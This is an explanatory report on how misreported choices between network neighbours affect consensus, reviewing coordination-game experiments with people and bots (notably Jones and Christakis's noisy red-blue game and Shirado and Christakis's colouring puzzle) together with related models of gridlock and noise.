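# How misreported choices between neighbours affect consensus in networked groups

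## What does it mean for a networked group to agree, and where can noise enter?

A networked group is a set of people, animals or machines in which each member can see only some of the others. A company spread over forty offices is one, and so is a swarm of drones, but a small jury around one table hardly counts, since everyone there sees everyone. Physicists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists have asked how such a group comes to share a single choice when nobody is in charge or can see the whole group. Sometimes the choice matters in itself, as with a vote. Often it matters only because others make it too, as with which side of the road to drive on. Physicists call the subject opinion dynamics, which Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) review at length in *Opinion dynamics*.

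Much of the theory assumes that members see each other's choices correctly. In practice, a message may be garbled or a colleague may misremember who backed what, and people then act on the wrong information.

### Networks, games and update rules

A group can be drawn as a network, with a dot for each member and a link between any two members who can see each other's choices. Linked members are called neighbours, however far apart they live. Members are usually called "agents", a term that covers both people and programs. A complete network, in which every member is a neighbour of every other, is the easiest to analyse but the least like a real village.

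A coordination game gives agents a reason to agree. In the simplest version of the game that Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) analyse in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, each agent chooses between two options, say blue and red, and scores one point for each neighbour who has made the same choice. An agent with three blue neighbours and one red one scores 3 by choosing blue and 1 by choosing red. If the whole network is blue, every agent has the highest score available and would score less by switching alone. The same is true if the whole network is red, and neither colour is better.

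Players earn points only for agreeing with their neighbours, not for agreement across the whole group, and they need not know how big the group is. Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran a game of this type with people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. Pairs of network neighbours tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, winning 50 cents for a match and losing 25 for a mismatch. Other experiments pay out only if the whole group is unanimous, and some of those pay people extra when their own favourite wins, which gives them a reason to hold out.

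An update rule determines an agent's next choice from what it sees of its neighbours. Under best response, the agent picks whatever scores highest against its neighbours' current choices. If each match scores one point, this is the majority rule, under which the agent picks the colour that most neighbours show. *Active Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (2014) applies this rule to sensor networks, where each sensor corrects its own reading by switching to its neighbourhood's majority. Ties need a convention, and in *Majority networks and local consensus algorithm* a tied agent keeps its current colour.

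The copying rule, better known as the voter model, is cruder. An agent picks one neighbour at random and adopts its colour. The three-sample majority rule falls in between. An agent looks at three randomly drawn members and adopts the colour that most of them show. Becchetti, Clementi and Natale (2020) point out in *Consensus Dynamics* that three is the smallest sample that can behave differently from copying, because drawing two and flipping a coin for ties is equivalent to copying one random neighbour. The averaging rule, or DeGroot model, needs numerical opinions. Each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.

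These rules can give different results for the same neighbours. If an agent has three blue neighbours and one red one, it turns blue for certain under the majority rule. Under the copying rule it turns blue with probability 75%, and under three-sample majority, drawing from those four with repeats allowed, 84%. If blue is 1 and red is 0, equal-weight averaging leaves the agent at 0.75, which is neither colour.

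### Consensus, near-consensus and gridlock

Strict consensus means that every member of the group makes the same choice. Without noise, a group that reaches it under any of these rules stays there, because an agent who sees only blue cannot switch to red.

Noise can break unanimity. Suppose a thousand agents are all blue, each follows the three-sample majority rule, and each report has a 10% chance of showing the wrong colour. An agent turns red if at least two of its three reports are false, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. So about 28 of the thousand will be red one round later. Their presence makes red reports more common, so the red share grows a little more before levelling off. *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise* (d'Amore and Ziccardi, 2021) derives a formula that gives a steady state of roughly 94% blue and 6% red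 for a large group. The share stays steady even though different agents turn red each round.

That state is near-consensus, a large, long-lasting majority for one choice with a minority that noise keeps renewing. Its name and definition vary between papers. *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions* (d'Amore, Clementi and Natale, 2020) uses the term metastable consensus and requires only that the majority's lead stay proportional to the size of the group. Becchetti and colleagues define a stricter "stable almost consensus", in which the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the group grows, so a steady 6% minority would not qualify.

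Gridlock is a different failure that can occur without noise. The group falls short of its goal, but no single member can gain by changing alone. Suppose six agents form two triangles, one all blue and one all red, with a single link joining a corner of one to a corner of the other. The blue agent on that link scores 2 because it matches two of its three neighbours, and it would score 1 by switching. The other two blue agents have only blue neighbours, so they would also lose by switching. The same is true on the red side. The group is stuck with six of its seven links joining agents who match, although full agreement would give the two linked agents one more point each and lower nobody's score.

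The same thing happens at larger scale. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) notes that agents on a grid who follow their local majority usually but not always end in consensus. A straight boundary between a blue region and a red one can last forever, because each agent along it has three of its four neighbours on its own side. Something similar happened among Centola and Baronchelli's players when each had only four network neighbours. The groups split into blocs that used different names for the same face, and the blocs were still there after 25 rounds. The game was too short to show whether the groups were permanently stuck or just converging very slowly.

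Gridlock also arises when the aim is to differ. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave groups of 20 a colouring puzzle in which everyone needed a different colour from all their neighbours. In one game, after 105 seconds, two neighbours still had the same colour even though every player had picked one of the colours least common among their neighbours, so nobody could reduce the number of conflicts by changing colour alone.

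Three things are worth measuring: whether the group agrees, how soon, and how long the agreement lasts. The usual measure of speed is the consensus time, which *Undecided State Dynamics with Many Opinions* (2026) defines as the number of steps until all agents hold the same opinion. In some models all agents update at each step, while in others only one does, so for a thousand agents, ten thousand single updates amount to about ten rounds. How long agreement lasts is only a question when there is noise, and theorists usually describe how this duration grows with the size of the group.

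### Kinds of noise

Starnini and colleagues caution that "noise" can mean many different things in models of opinion. The differences matter a good deal for what follows.

A misreport occurs when an agent sees a neighbour's choice wrongly, for example seeing red when the neighbour has chosen blue. In the basic model, each report goes wrong independently of the others, and blue and red choices are equally likely to be misreported. The two directions of a link can also fail separately, so that Ann sees Bob's choice wrongly while Bob sees hers correctly. Jones and Christakis (2024) built their experiment that way in *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*.

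A missing report never arrives. The agent has less to go on, but nothing it has is false.

Behavioural randomness enters through the agent rather than the link. The agent sees its neighbours' true choices but sometimes makes its own at random. Shirado and Christakis added software players, or bots, to some of their groups, and these picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition. Economists often prefer a smoother version, logit choice, in which the agent chooses blue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here Δ is the number of points by which blue beats red, and β sets how sharply the agent responds to that difference. With three blue neighbours and one red, Δ is 2, and the agent picks blue 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. Mistakes that lose more points are therefore rarer, which seems about right for people.

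Misreports and behavioural randomness can each make an agent surrounded by blue turn red, but they differ in what neighbours see. If Ann turns red at random, all her neighbours correctly see red, whereas a misreport of her colour on one link misleads only the neighbour at the other end.

Where opinions are numbers, noise usually means a random amount added to the number, so that an opinion of 6.0 becomes 6.2.

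Finally, errors can be biased, as when a faulty channel sometimes turns blue into red but never red into blue. Consensus on red is then stable but consensus on blue is not, so the interesting question is how long a blue majority can last. Comparisons of results should separate this case from symmetric errors, as d'Amore and Ziccardi do.

### Putting a number on it

The misreport rate, f, is the probability that a neighbour's choice between two options appears as the opposite one. It is often easier to work with the reliability, κ = 1 − 2f, which is the fraction of the true signal that remains on average. If blue is +1 and red is −1, a blue neighbour appears on average as (1 − f) × 1 + f × (−1) = 1 − 2f. The reliability is 1 for perfect reports and 0 at f = 0.5, where a report is no better than a coin flip.

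Missing reports can be measured on the same scale. Akyol and Vasconcelos show that if a share ε of reports never arrives and the agent counts each missing one as zero, the reliability κ is 1 − ε. Losing 20% of reports therefore leaves κ at 0.8, and so does falsifying 10% of them. A false report lowers κ twice as much as a missing one because it removes a true vote and adds a wrong one.

Papers measure noise differently, so their numbers are easy to confuse. Some give the probability r that a random report replaces the true one. With two options, half of those random reports are correct, so r = 2f and κ = 1 − r. d'Amore and Ziccardi use r, so their critical value of 1/3 corresponds to f = 1/6. The 2020 paper by d'Amore and colleagues also gives a critical value of 1/6, but its agents can report being undecided, and 1/6 is the probability of each of the two possible wrong messages. That value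 corresponds to r = 1/2, so it is unrelated to the 1/6 derived from d'Amore and Ziccardi.

The r convention does have the advantage of making the effect of noise easier to picture. d'Amore and Ziccardi note that in a complete network, random replacement has the same effect as adding stubborn agents, who never change their minds. For example, 80 agents with f = 0.1 (so r = 0.2) behave as they would with perfect reports and 20 extra members, 10 always blue and 10 always red.

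### Four blue neighbours

κ is an average, and an agent acts on what it sees at one moment. Take an agent with four neighbours, all of whom have chosen blue. The chance that all four reports are true is (1 − f)⁴, and the chance that exactly one is false is 4f(1 − f)³. Everything else means two or more false reports. Two produce a tie, and three or four produce an apparent red majority.

| f | r | κ | At least one false report | Two or more (a tie or worse) |
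|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 34.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 68.4% | 26.2% |

Doubling f from 0.05 to 0.1 nearly doubles the chance of seeing a false choice, but it makes a tie or worse nearly four times as likely, because a tie takes two errors at once. A majority rule therefore protects an agent against a single error. An agent who copies one neighbour has no such protection and turns red with probability f.

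A tie or worse is more likely to occur somewhere in a group than for any one member. If sixteen agents are all blue and have four neighbours each, the chance that at least one of them faces a tie or worse at a given moment is about 20% at f = 0.05 and 58% at f = 0.1.

This suggests that misreports only hinder agreement, and they did in Jones and Christakis's experiment, where groups had to become unanimous and did so less often and more slowly. Yet in the colouring puzzle a little randomness helped. Placing three bots that chose at random 10% of the time in the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. The six agents in their two triangles suggest a reason, since they have no incentive to change their choices but might change them by mistake. However, in Jones and Christakis's experiment neighbours had to match and the errors were in what they saw,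 while in the colouring puzzle neighbours had to differ and the errors were in what some players did. Either difference could explain why random error hurt one group and helped the other.

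## What happened when people played a consensus game with false reports?

Jones and Christakis recruited 3,456 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies, and put them into 216 groups of 16. Each group had five minutes for all its members to choose the same colour, red or blue. Players could switch colours as often as they liked, their neighbours saw each switch immediately, and the game ended as soon as all 16 matched. Players could show each other only their colour. In other experiments of this kind, players could also send text messages, as in *Does communication help people coordinate?*, or had adversaries among them, as in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018).

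Players earned more if their group settled on their own team's colour, and more if it agreed quickly. One team, made up of half the group, earned $1.25 each if everyone settled on one colour and $0.75 each if everyone settled on the other. The other team had the reverse deal. If time ran out, nobody earned a bonus. Each player could also earn up to a further dollar, which shrank steadily over time, so a group that finished halfway through earned an extra 50 cents each. Holding out for the better-paid colour was worth it only if the other team gave way fairly soon.

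The network was the same in every game. Each player had four neighbours: some had only teammates, while those on the border between the two teams had three teammates and one opponent. If all 16 players had started on their preferred colour, the natural choice, and then strictly followed the majority of their neighbours, nobody would have changed colour and the group would never have reached consensus, because even border players would have seen three of their four neighbours on their own side.

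One player on each team was given the title of leader and a gold border on the screen, but no extra information or powers. Jones and Christakis mainly wanted to know whether the distance between the two leaders mattered, so they placed them one, two, three or four links apart.

Every 15 seconds, the software made each direction of each link false with a probability of 0%, 5% or 10%, depending on the group. A direction made false stayed that way until the next draw. Links to and from the leaders were exempt. The experimenters did not tell players that links could be false.

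In the notation used here, f was 0, 0.05 or 0.10 on the exposed links, so κ was 1, 0.9 or 0.8. The network has 64 one-way links. When the leaders are not neighbours, 16 of these links touch a leader and the other 48 are exposed, so the average misreport rate over the whole network is 3.75% when f is 0.05 and 7.5% when f is 0.10.

### Fewer groups agreed

There were twelve conditions, combining four leader distances with three noise levels, and 18 groups in each. The table shows how many groups reached consensus.

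| Links between the leaders | No noise | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| 2 | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 3 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| 4 | 7 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| All distances | 24 of 72 (33%) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 9 of 72 (12.5%) |

Jones and Christakis fitted a linear model to the chance of success, with noise (f) and leader distance as predictors, and got a slope of −2.083 for noise (p = 0.003). The slope is the predicted change as f goes from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.10 lowers the predicted chance of consensus by about 21 percentage points. The bottom row shows the same drop, with success falling 20.8 points, from 33.3% to 12.5%, as f rises by 0.10. Because the three noise levels are evenly spaced and have 72 groups each, the middle one does not affect the slope.

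The evidence of harm at 5% noise is thin on its own. The gap between no noise and 5% is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so luck could easily account for it. The gap between no noise and 10% is 21 points, give or take 13. Jones and Christakis also registered their tests of noise and distance before running the experiment, so they did not pick the effect out of many possible ones.

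Leader distance had no detectable effect (p = 0.13). Across the rows, noise appears very harmful when the leaders were neighbours and almost harmless when they were three links apart, but each cell had only 18 groups, and a test for an interaction between noise and leader distance was not significant.

### Did noise also slow them down?

To analyse how quickly groups finished, Jones and Christakis used a Cox model, a standard method for data on how long something takes to happen. The model compares the hazard between conditions. At each moment, the hazard is how likely a group that is still playing is to finish in the next instant. They report a hazard ratio for noise of 2.670 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0000267, which looks implausibly small.

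The ratio is so small because it again compares f = 0 with f = 1, a hypothetical game in which every exposed report is false. The model assumes that the hazard is multiplied by e^(bf), where b is the natural logarithm of the ratio, about −10.53. At f = 0.05 this gives e^(−0.527), or 0.59, and at f = 0.10 it gives e^(−1.053), or 0.35. A group with 10% noise was therefore about a third as likely as a noise-free group to finish in any given second.

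Jones and Christakis also conclude that the groups that did agree took longer to do so, but this is less certain. A Cox model normally counts a group that runs out of time as still unfinished at 300 seconds. If theirs did, a lower hazard could reflect only fewer successes. Two thirds of the noise-free groups were unfinished at the end. With a hazard 0.35 times as high, 0.667 to the power 0.35, or 87%, would be unfinished and 13% successful, close to the observed 12.5%. The hazard ratio therefore adds little to the counts in the table. The article gives no average finishing times for each noise level, and with only nine successes at 10% noise, such an average would be rough anyway.

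### Five false links out of forty-eight

The misreport rate f applies to all 48 exposed links at once, so an average of 2.4 reports are false at any moment at f = 0.05, and 4.8 at f = 0.10. The chance that all 48 reports are true is about 8.5% (0.95⁴⁸) at the lower rate and 0.6% (0.9⁴⁸) at the higher one. A five-minute game has 20 draws, one every 15 seconds, so about 83% of groups would get at least one draw with every report true at the lower rate, and about 12% would at the higher one.

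Groups did not need such a spell to succeed, because the game counted the colours players had chosen, even if screens still showed false ones. That 12% is close to the 12.5% of groups that succeeded, but this is probably a coincidence, since only a quarter of the groups at 5% agreed.

The effect of a false report depends on when it arrives. Early on, a player whose neighbours are all red may see one falsely turn blue and be tempted to switch. Jones and Christakis thought it plausible that such errors would trick people into compromise, much as bots that chose at random had sped up the colouring game. Late in the game, the errors work against consensus. Suppose 15 of the 16 players are blue. Nearly every false report then shows a blue player as red, so at f = 0.10 four or five players each see a blue neighbour as red, just when the blue players need to keep their colour.

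### The same kind of game without noise

Two thirds of the noise-free groups also failed, a higher failure rate than in an earlier experiment with a similar task. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) reported 81 games in which 36 students at the University of Pennsylvania had one minute to agree on red or blue, with no false reports. As with Jones and Christakis, players preferred different colours and earned nothing unless everyone agreed. The students solved 55 of the 81 games, in 43.9 seconds on average. They solved 19 of the 27 games that offered the same payments as Jones and Christakis, $1.25 and $0.75.

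So a group more than twice the size, with a fifth of the time, succeeded about twice as often. The network probably explains part of the difference. Kearns and colleagues varied theirs while keeping the number of links almost constant. In 27 games a well-connected minority wanted one colour and everyone else wanted the other, and the students solved 24 of those, always on the minority's colour. They solved 31 of the 54 games in which the group split into equal teams. That included 14 of 18 when most links ran between the teams, and 17 of 36 when links ran mainly within teams or were evenly balanced. Of the equal-team games, they solved 11 of the 27 with randomly placed links, which produce few hubs.

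Jones and Christakis's network had equal teams, few links between them and no hubs. Compared with those figures, 33% is low but not extraordinary. The players also differed. Kearns and colleagues had one group of students play all 81 games in a single session, although their results did not improve noticeably during the evening.

Stubborn players explain few of the failures. In the 26 games the students failed to solve, there were 30 cases of a player disagreeing with all of their neighbours when time ran out. Only five games failed because someone had done so for more than the last two seconds. Most players agreed with at least one neighbour, and often the group ran out of time before one colour had spread to everyone.

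### What one false report does to a player

Kearns and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced their students' behaviour fairly well. A player picks each colour with a probability proportional to its payment multiplied by the share of neighbours showing it. For example, if a player earns $1.25 for blue and $0.75 for red and sees three red neighbours out of four, red gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and blue gets 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, so the player picks red 64% of the time. When simulated players followed this rule, the times they took to agree had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' times.

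The payments match, so we can compare the rule with what Jones and Christakis's players did. The table shows how much of the time players who could see their own team's leader had the lower-paid colour selected.

| Neighbours on the lower-paid colour | The rule | Players whose leader held out | Players whose leader gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| 2 of 4 | 38% | 30% | 39% |
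| 3 of 4 | 64% | 45% | 57% |

The rule predicts players' choices well when one or two of their four neighbours show the lower-paid colour, but it overestimates how often players give way when three or four do. With all four, it predicts that a player always gives way. In Jones and Christakis's game, leaders in that position had the lower-paid colour selected 77% of the time, and players in similar positions who could not see their leader had it selected 61% of the time. With three of four neighbours, the figure for players who could not see their leader was 47%. As a rough guide, then, one false report could make a surrounded player about 14 percentage points less likely to give way.

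These figures may also explain why the errors did not help. People already tried their less-preferred colour more than 10% of the time when only one neighbour had chosen it. Jones and Christakis suggest that such players had no gridlock for the errors to break, so the errors only distracted them. This is a reasonable reading, but they offered it after seeing the result, and their analyses of individual behaviour were exploratory.

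### How far the result carries

False reports made consensus rarer in this game, but several features of the experiment's design make it hard to say how much harm they would do elsewhere.

The most obvious limitation is that the experiment used only one network. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral Dynamics and Influence in Networked Coloring and Consensus*, found that more long-distance links made consensus easier for people. More ties between the teams might have raised the success rate without noise and changed how much noise lowered it. Because the success rate without noise was 33%, 10% noise could not have lowered it by more than 33 percentage points. Groups that barely manage to agree may also be more likely to fail when noise is added than groups that agree easily.

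The players' conflicting preferences probably matter too. A player who prefers blue and sees a neighbour apparently holding out for blue has a reason to wait. If both colours had paid the same, the false report would still have been a nuisance, but it would not have encouraged the player to hold out.

Two of the 16 players were leaders, who always saw their neighbours' choices correctly and whose own choices were always seen correctly. Jones and Christakis did this to keep the leaders' influence as strong as possible, and they leave open what effect noisy leaders would have. I would be surprised if exposing the leaders to noise helped, so 21 points may understate the harm from 10% noise on every link.

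Each error lasted 15 seconds, which probably also mattered, because a false colour that stays fixed that long looks like a neighbour's real choice. If the software had drawn new errors every second, a player who kept watching could have averaged them out, and the flickering would have revealed the noise.

A straight line is a useful summary of a probability only over a short range. Between f = 0 and f = 0.10 it fits well, predicting success rates of 34%, 24% and 13% at the three noise levels tested. Beyond that range, it reaches zero at about f = 0.16 and predicts an impossible −70% at f = 0.5. Two noise levels above zero are too few to tell whether success declines steadily or collapses suddenly a little further on.

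### When the private evidence is wrong

*Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) used a consensus game in which some players got wrong private hints, but all saw their neighbours' actual choices rather than false reports. Groups of 10, 15 or 20 had to agree on red or blue. Only one colour was correct, and everybody earned 50 cents a round if all of them chose it. At the start, 60% of the players got a hint of the right colour and 40% got a hint of the wrong one. Nobody had any reason to prefer a colour except that it might be correct.

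Undergraduates at the University of Southern California succeeded in 82% of rounds in groups of 10 and 70% in groups of 15. A wrong hint made little difference, because they could watch their neighbours and change their minds. They ended on the correct colour 88% of the time after a right hint and 84% after a wrong one. They also had a clue that Jones and Christakis's players lacked, because agreement on the wrong colour did not stop the clock. A player whose neighbours all agreed while time kept running could tell that the group had not all chosen the correct colour. In groups of 10, the undergraduates all chose the wrong colour and then switched away from it in 32% of rounds, and stayed on it in only 1%.

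High-school students in the same game succeeded in 26% of rounds in groups of 10 and 21% in groups of 15. They switched less often and tended to keep their choice once their neighbourhood agreed. The gap in success rates between the two sets of students is larger than the gap between no noise and 10% noise in Jones and Christakis's experiment, so little can be concluded from comparing success rates across different player pools.

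The placement of the wrong hints also mattered. A player surrounded by others with the same wrong hint sees only confirmation of it. In groups of 20, the undergraduates solved 45% of rounds when they had more neighbours and the wrong hints were spread evenly, but only 5% when they had fewer neighbours and the wrong hints were grouped in one or two clusters.

False reports may be harder to cope with than wrong evidence, because people can check a wrong hint against their neighbours, while a false report makes that check less reliable. But Brocas and Carrillo's players also shared one goal, and this alone could account for much of the difference between coping with 40% wrong evidence and failing to cope with 10% wrong reports.

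### One error seen by one person, or by everyone

Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied noise more like Jones and Christakis's in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked each person to estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. The temperature was a number between 50 and 250 that stayed the same throughout. Every player's thermometer was exactly right, though the instructions warned that it might not be. From the second round on, players also saw the other three members' previous estimates, which the instructions said could be noisy too.

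In some groups, players saw their colleagues' actual estimates. In others, the software added a whole number between −5 and 5 to the estimates. These errors were either independent, so that each viewer saw a colleague's estimate with a different error, or shared, so that all three colleagues saw the same wrong number.

The errors are the same size either way, but they affect the group more when everyone sees the same error in a person's estimate. A random whole number between −5 and 5 has a variance of 10. Four people who each see three others receive 12 reports a round. If each report has its own error, the average of all 12 errors has a variance of 10/12, or 0.83. If each person's estimate carries a single error, there are only four errors to average, and the variance is 10/4, or 2.5. Shared errors therefore triple the variance of the group's average error, and they tend to push everyone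 the same way.

Salahshour and colleagues counted the rounds in which a group clustered closely around a number at least 5 units from the truth. Groups with shared errors did this in 21.7% of rounds, compared with 10.0% for groups with independent errors and 16.2% for groups with true reports. About half the groups in each condition did it at least once, so the conditions differed mainly in how long groups stayed clustered around a wrong number. Players moved towards their colleagues' estimates just as strongly under both kinds of error, which suggests that groups with shared errors did worse because the errors were shared, not because players trusted others more.

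The figure for independent errors is lower than the one for true reports, and groups with independent errors were also more likely to leave a wrong agreement. Noise may therefore help, but the benefit seems modest, because players' average error did not differ reliably between either noisy condition and the groups with true reports. The gap between shared errors and true reports could also be due to chance (p = 0.28). The difference between the two kinds of error is more reliable (p = 0.016).

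Players here earned money for being close to the true temperature, not for agreeing with each other, so a little independent noise that loosened a mistaken agreement did not reduce their earnings. In Jones and Christakis's game, any loosening of agreement delayed the payout. The errors in that game were independent, and each misled only one viewer. A wrong entry on a board that the whole team reads would mislead all four of a player's neighbours at once. The misreport rate f would be no higher, but Salahshour and colleagues' results suggest that a group would have more trouble recovering from such an error.

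## Why does random error help some groups and hurt others?

False reports made agreement rarer in Jones and Christakis's groups, but a little randomness helped groups solve a colouring puzzle faster in an experiment run seven years earlier. For that experiment, Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions, each on a network of 20 members. The software built a new network for each session by adding members one at a time and linking each newcomer to two others, favouring those who already had many links. A few members therefore had far more neighbours than the rest. Players chose green, orange or purple, and the group succeeded once no two neighbours shared a colour. The bonus shrank to nothing over five minutes. Every network was solvable, but some had only 6 solutions and others had 13,824.

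Thirty sessions had only human players. In 180 others, three bots replaced three of the people, and nobody told the players. Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as a person reacts. It normally chose the colour that was rarest among its neighbours, but 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the session, it picked one of the three colours at random. The bots occupied the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones, or random ones. The table gives the number of sessions solved and the median time, with unsolved sessions counted as 300 seconds.

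| Bots' random choices | Best-connected positions | Random positions | Least-connected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 of 20 (171 s) | 9 of 20 (300 s) | 10 of 20 (267 s) |
| 10% | 17 of 20 (103 s) | 11 of 20 (269 s) | 13 of 20 (159 s) |
| 30% | 10 of 20 (298 s) | 10 of 20 (297 s) | 14 of 20 (71 s) |

The groups without bots solved 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. Of the nine bot treatments, only the one that put bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions did significantly better (p = 0.015).

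That result is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The gain is mostly in speed, because the difference in sessions finished, 17 of 20 against 20 of 30, is 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23. With nine comparisons, one could also look good by chance, although a test of all the treatments together still rejected the idea that they were equivalent (p = 0.024). Results from 20 sessions can be erratic. The bottom right cell has the fastest median in the table, yet six of its sessions never finished, and overall it did not differ reliably from the groups without bots. A follow-up with 340 new people and the same 20 networks is more reassuring. This time the players knew which neighbours were bots, and the typical session took 153 seconds. Chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier 103.

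In the remaining 20 sessions, three well-connected members kept fixed colours taken from a known solution. These groups did about as well as those with three 10% bots, even though the bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

### How a random move frees a stuck group

Shirado and Christakis distinguished conflicts that one of the two players could fix, by switching to the colour least common among their neighbours, from conflicts that neither could fix alone. In the best-connected positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made the second kind last longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time shortened the second kind but created many new conflicts. Only the bots that chose at random 10% of the time both reduced the number of conflicts and shortened the second kind.

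The bots also changed how people played. With bots that never erred, people experimented less and got stuck more. The 30% bots unsettled the whole network, including players at its edge. With the 10% bots, central players took more chances and those at the edge took fewer, and even conflicts between two humans with no link to a bot were resolved sooner. People liked their neighbours less as the bots became noisier, including the players who benefited.

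Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, simulated groups made up entirely of software agents, each choosing one of two colours and trying to differ from its neighbours. Their smallest example of a group getting stuck has six agents. Ann and Bob are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours who have no further links. Suppose Ann and Bob are both red and the other four are blue. Ann conflicts only with Bob, but if she turned blue she would conflict with her two other neighbours. Bob is in the same position, and the outer four have no conflicts, so nobody moves.

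Now suppose one of Ann's outer neighbours turns red at random. Ann then has two red neighbours and one blue one, so she turns blue if she gets to move before the outer neighbour changes back. Her other outer neighbour then clashes with her and turns red, which solves the puzzle.

If all six agents start with random colours, move in random order and never choose at random after that, they get stuck in 29 of 120 cases, or 24%. Let ρ be the chance that an agent is the kind that sometimes chooses at random. One such agent anywhere in the group is enough to break the deadlock, so the risk of staying stuck falls to 24% × (1 − ρ)⁶. If ρ is 0.15, the same share as three bots in a group of 20, the risk is 9%. If agents choose at random only when they have a conflict, the outer four never do, so only Ann or Bob can break the deadlock. The risk is then 24% × (1 − ρ)², or 17%.

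Randomness makes it harder for large groups to finish. If everyone picks at random 10% of the time, half of those picks are wrong, so about 5% of agents have the wrong colour even when the puzzle is otherwise solved. A group of 50 has no wrong colours about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), which is often enough to finish. For a group of 500, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion. In the simulations, no amount of this indiscriminate randomness worked well for 500 agents with two neighbours each on average. With 20 neighbours each, agents had enough information to do well without randomness, and adding it only made them do worse.

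The best remedy in those simulations was for agents to choose at random only when they had a conflict and no neighbour had changed colour in the previous cycle, that is, when things looked stuck. When nearly all agents followed this rule, they almost always found a solution, whatever the size of the network. Jones and Christakis's false reports were not timed this way, so they were as likely to occur when a group was making progress as when it was not.

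### Matching and differing

With two colours on the networks that Jones and colleagues used, the game about differing and the game about matching are the same, so the players' goals don't explain the two results. Those networks consist of two camps, with links only between camps. If we swap the names of the colours in one camp, neighbours who differed now match, and a random choice is still random. The trap with Ann and Bob becomes a matching game in which Ann's trio is all blue and Bob's is all red. These are the two triangles from the start of this report without the links between the outer members, and the same random move frees them.

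The trick fails with three colours, or when three members are all neighbours of one another, so it does not make the two human experiments equivalent. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) define "strict gridlock" in matching games as a state where every member has the most common colour among their neighbours but the group still has two or more colours. They prove that each colour must then have at least three members, so the smallest connected group that can be stuck this way has six people. A complete network can never be stuck, and neither can a ring, because each member of a ring has only two neighbours and would have to match both.

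### A bad move and a false belief

The source of the randomness seems to matter more than the goal. In 15 seconds, three bots at 10% make 30 decisions. About three are random, and one of those will by chance be the colour the bot would have chosen anyway, which leaves about two odd moves. Most last 1.5 seconds, because the bot then returns to its usual rule unless a neighbour has reacted in the meantime. Jones and Christakis's groups at f = 0.10 had four or five false reports at any moment, each lasting 15 seconds.

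A bot's odd move is real, so when a neighbour adjusts to it, others can build on that adjustment. A player who switches because of a false report is responding to a choice their neighbour did not make, and everyone else then sees a real switch with no good reason behind it.

A random move may also break up a finished solution, but three bots can do only limited damage. If all the humans have the right colours, all three bots are also right about 81% of the time when 10% of their moves are random, and about 51% of the time when 30% are.

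The colouring game offers some support for Jones and Christakis's suggestion that their own players had no gridlock for errors to break. In its all-human sessions, players made a move that increased their own conflicts in only about 4% of their chances to do so. When a single neighbour showed the lower-paid colour in the consensus game, people spent a much larger share of the time on that colour. A rate of moves and a share of time are different measures, but the gap is in the direction that fits the explanation.

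No experiment seems to have varied both the task and the source of the noise, so this explanation remains an inference from two studies that differ in several ways. Salahshour and colleagues came closest by comparing independent and shared errors, but all their groups did the same estimation task. Their result also suggests that being visible to everyone isn't what makes noise helpful. Shared errors kept their groups on wrong answers, while a bot's odd move, which all its neighbours see, got groups unstuck. One difference is that the bot's neighbours saw its true colour, whereas the shared errors misreported people's choices.

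### Two groups of five

False reports can also break gridlock, but an example shows why this rarely helps in practice. Ten people are split into two groups of five, one all blue and the other all red. All members of a group are neighbours, and a single link joins one member of each group. Everyone follows the majority rule and keeps their own colour in a tie. With true reports nobody ever changes colour, because the blue member on the link sees four blue neighbours and one red, and the other blue members see only blue.

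When f is 0.1 and new errors occur every round, a blue member with four blue neighbours turns red only if three or more reports are false. The probability of that is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or 0.37% (0.05% at f = 0.05). The member on the link needs fewer errors because one of its neighbours is already red, and it turns red 4.7% of the time. Whether or not it is on the link, a lone red member in a blue group turns back in the next round about 95% of the time, so the group converts only if other members turn red at almost the same time.

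If all ten update together, a calculation over the possible states of a group gives an average of roughly 3,000 rounds before one group switches to the other's colour. Errors can later split the ten again, but that takes around 18,000 rounds, so noise does favour agreement over a very long time. Jones and Christakis's game had 20 draws of errors, too few for this benefit to show up, whereas the harm began with the first draw.

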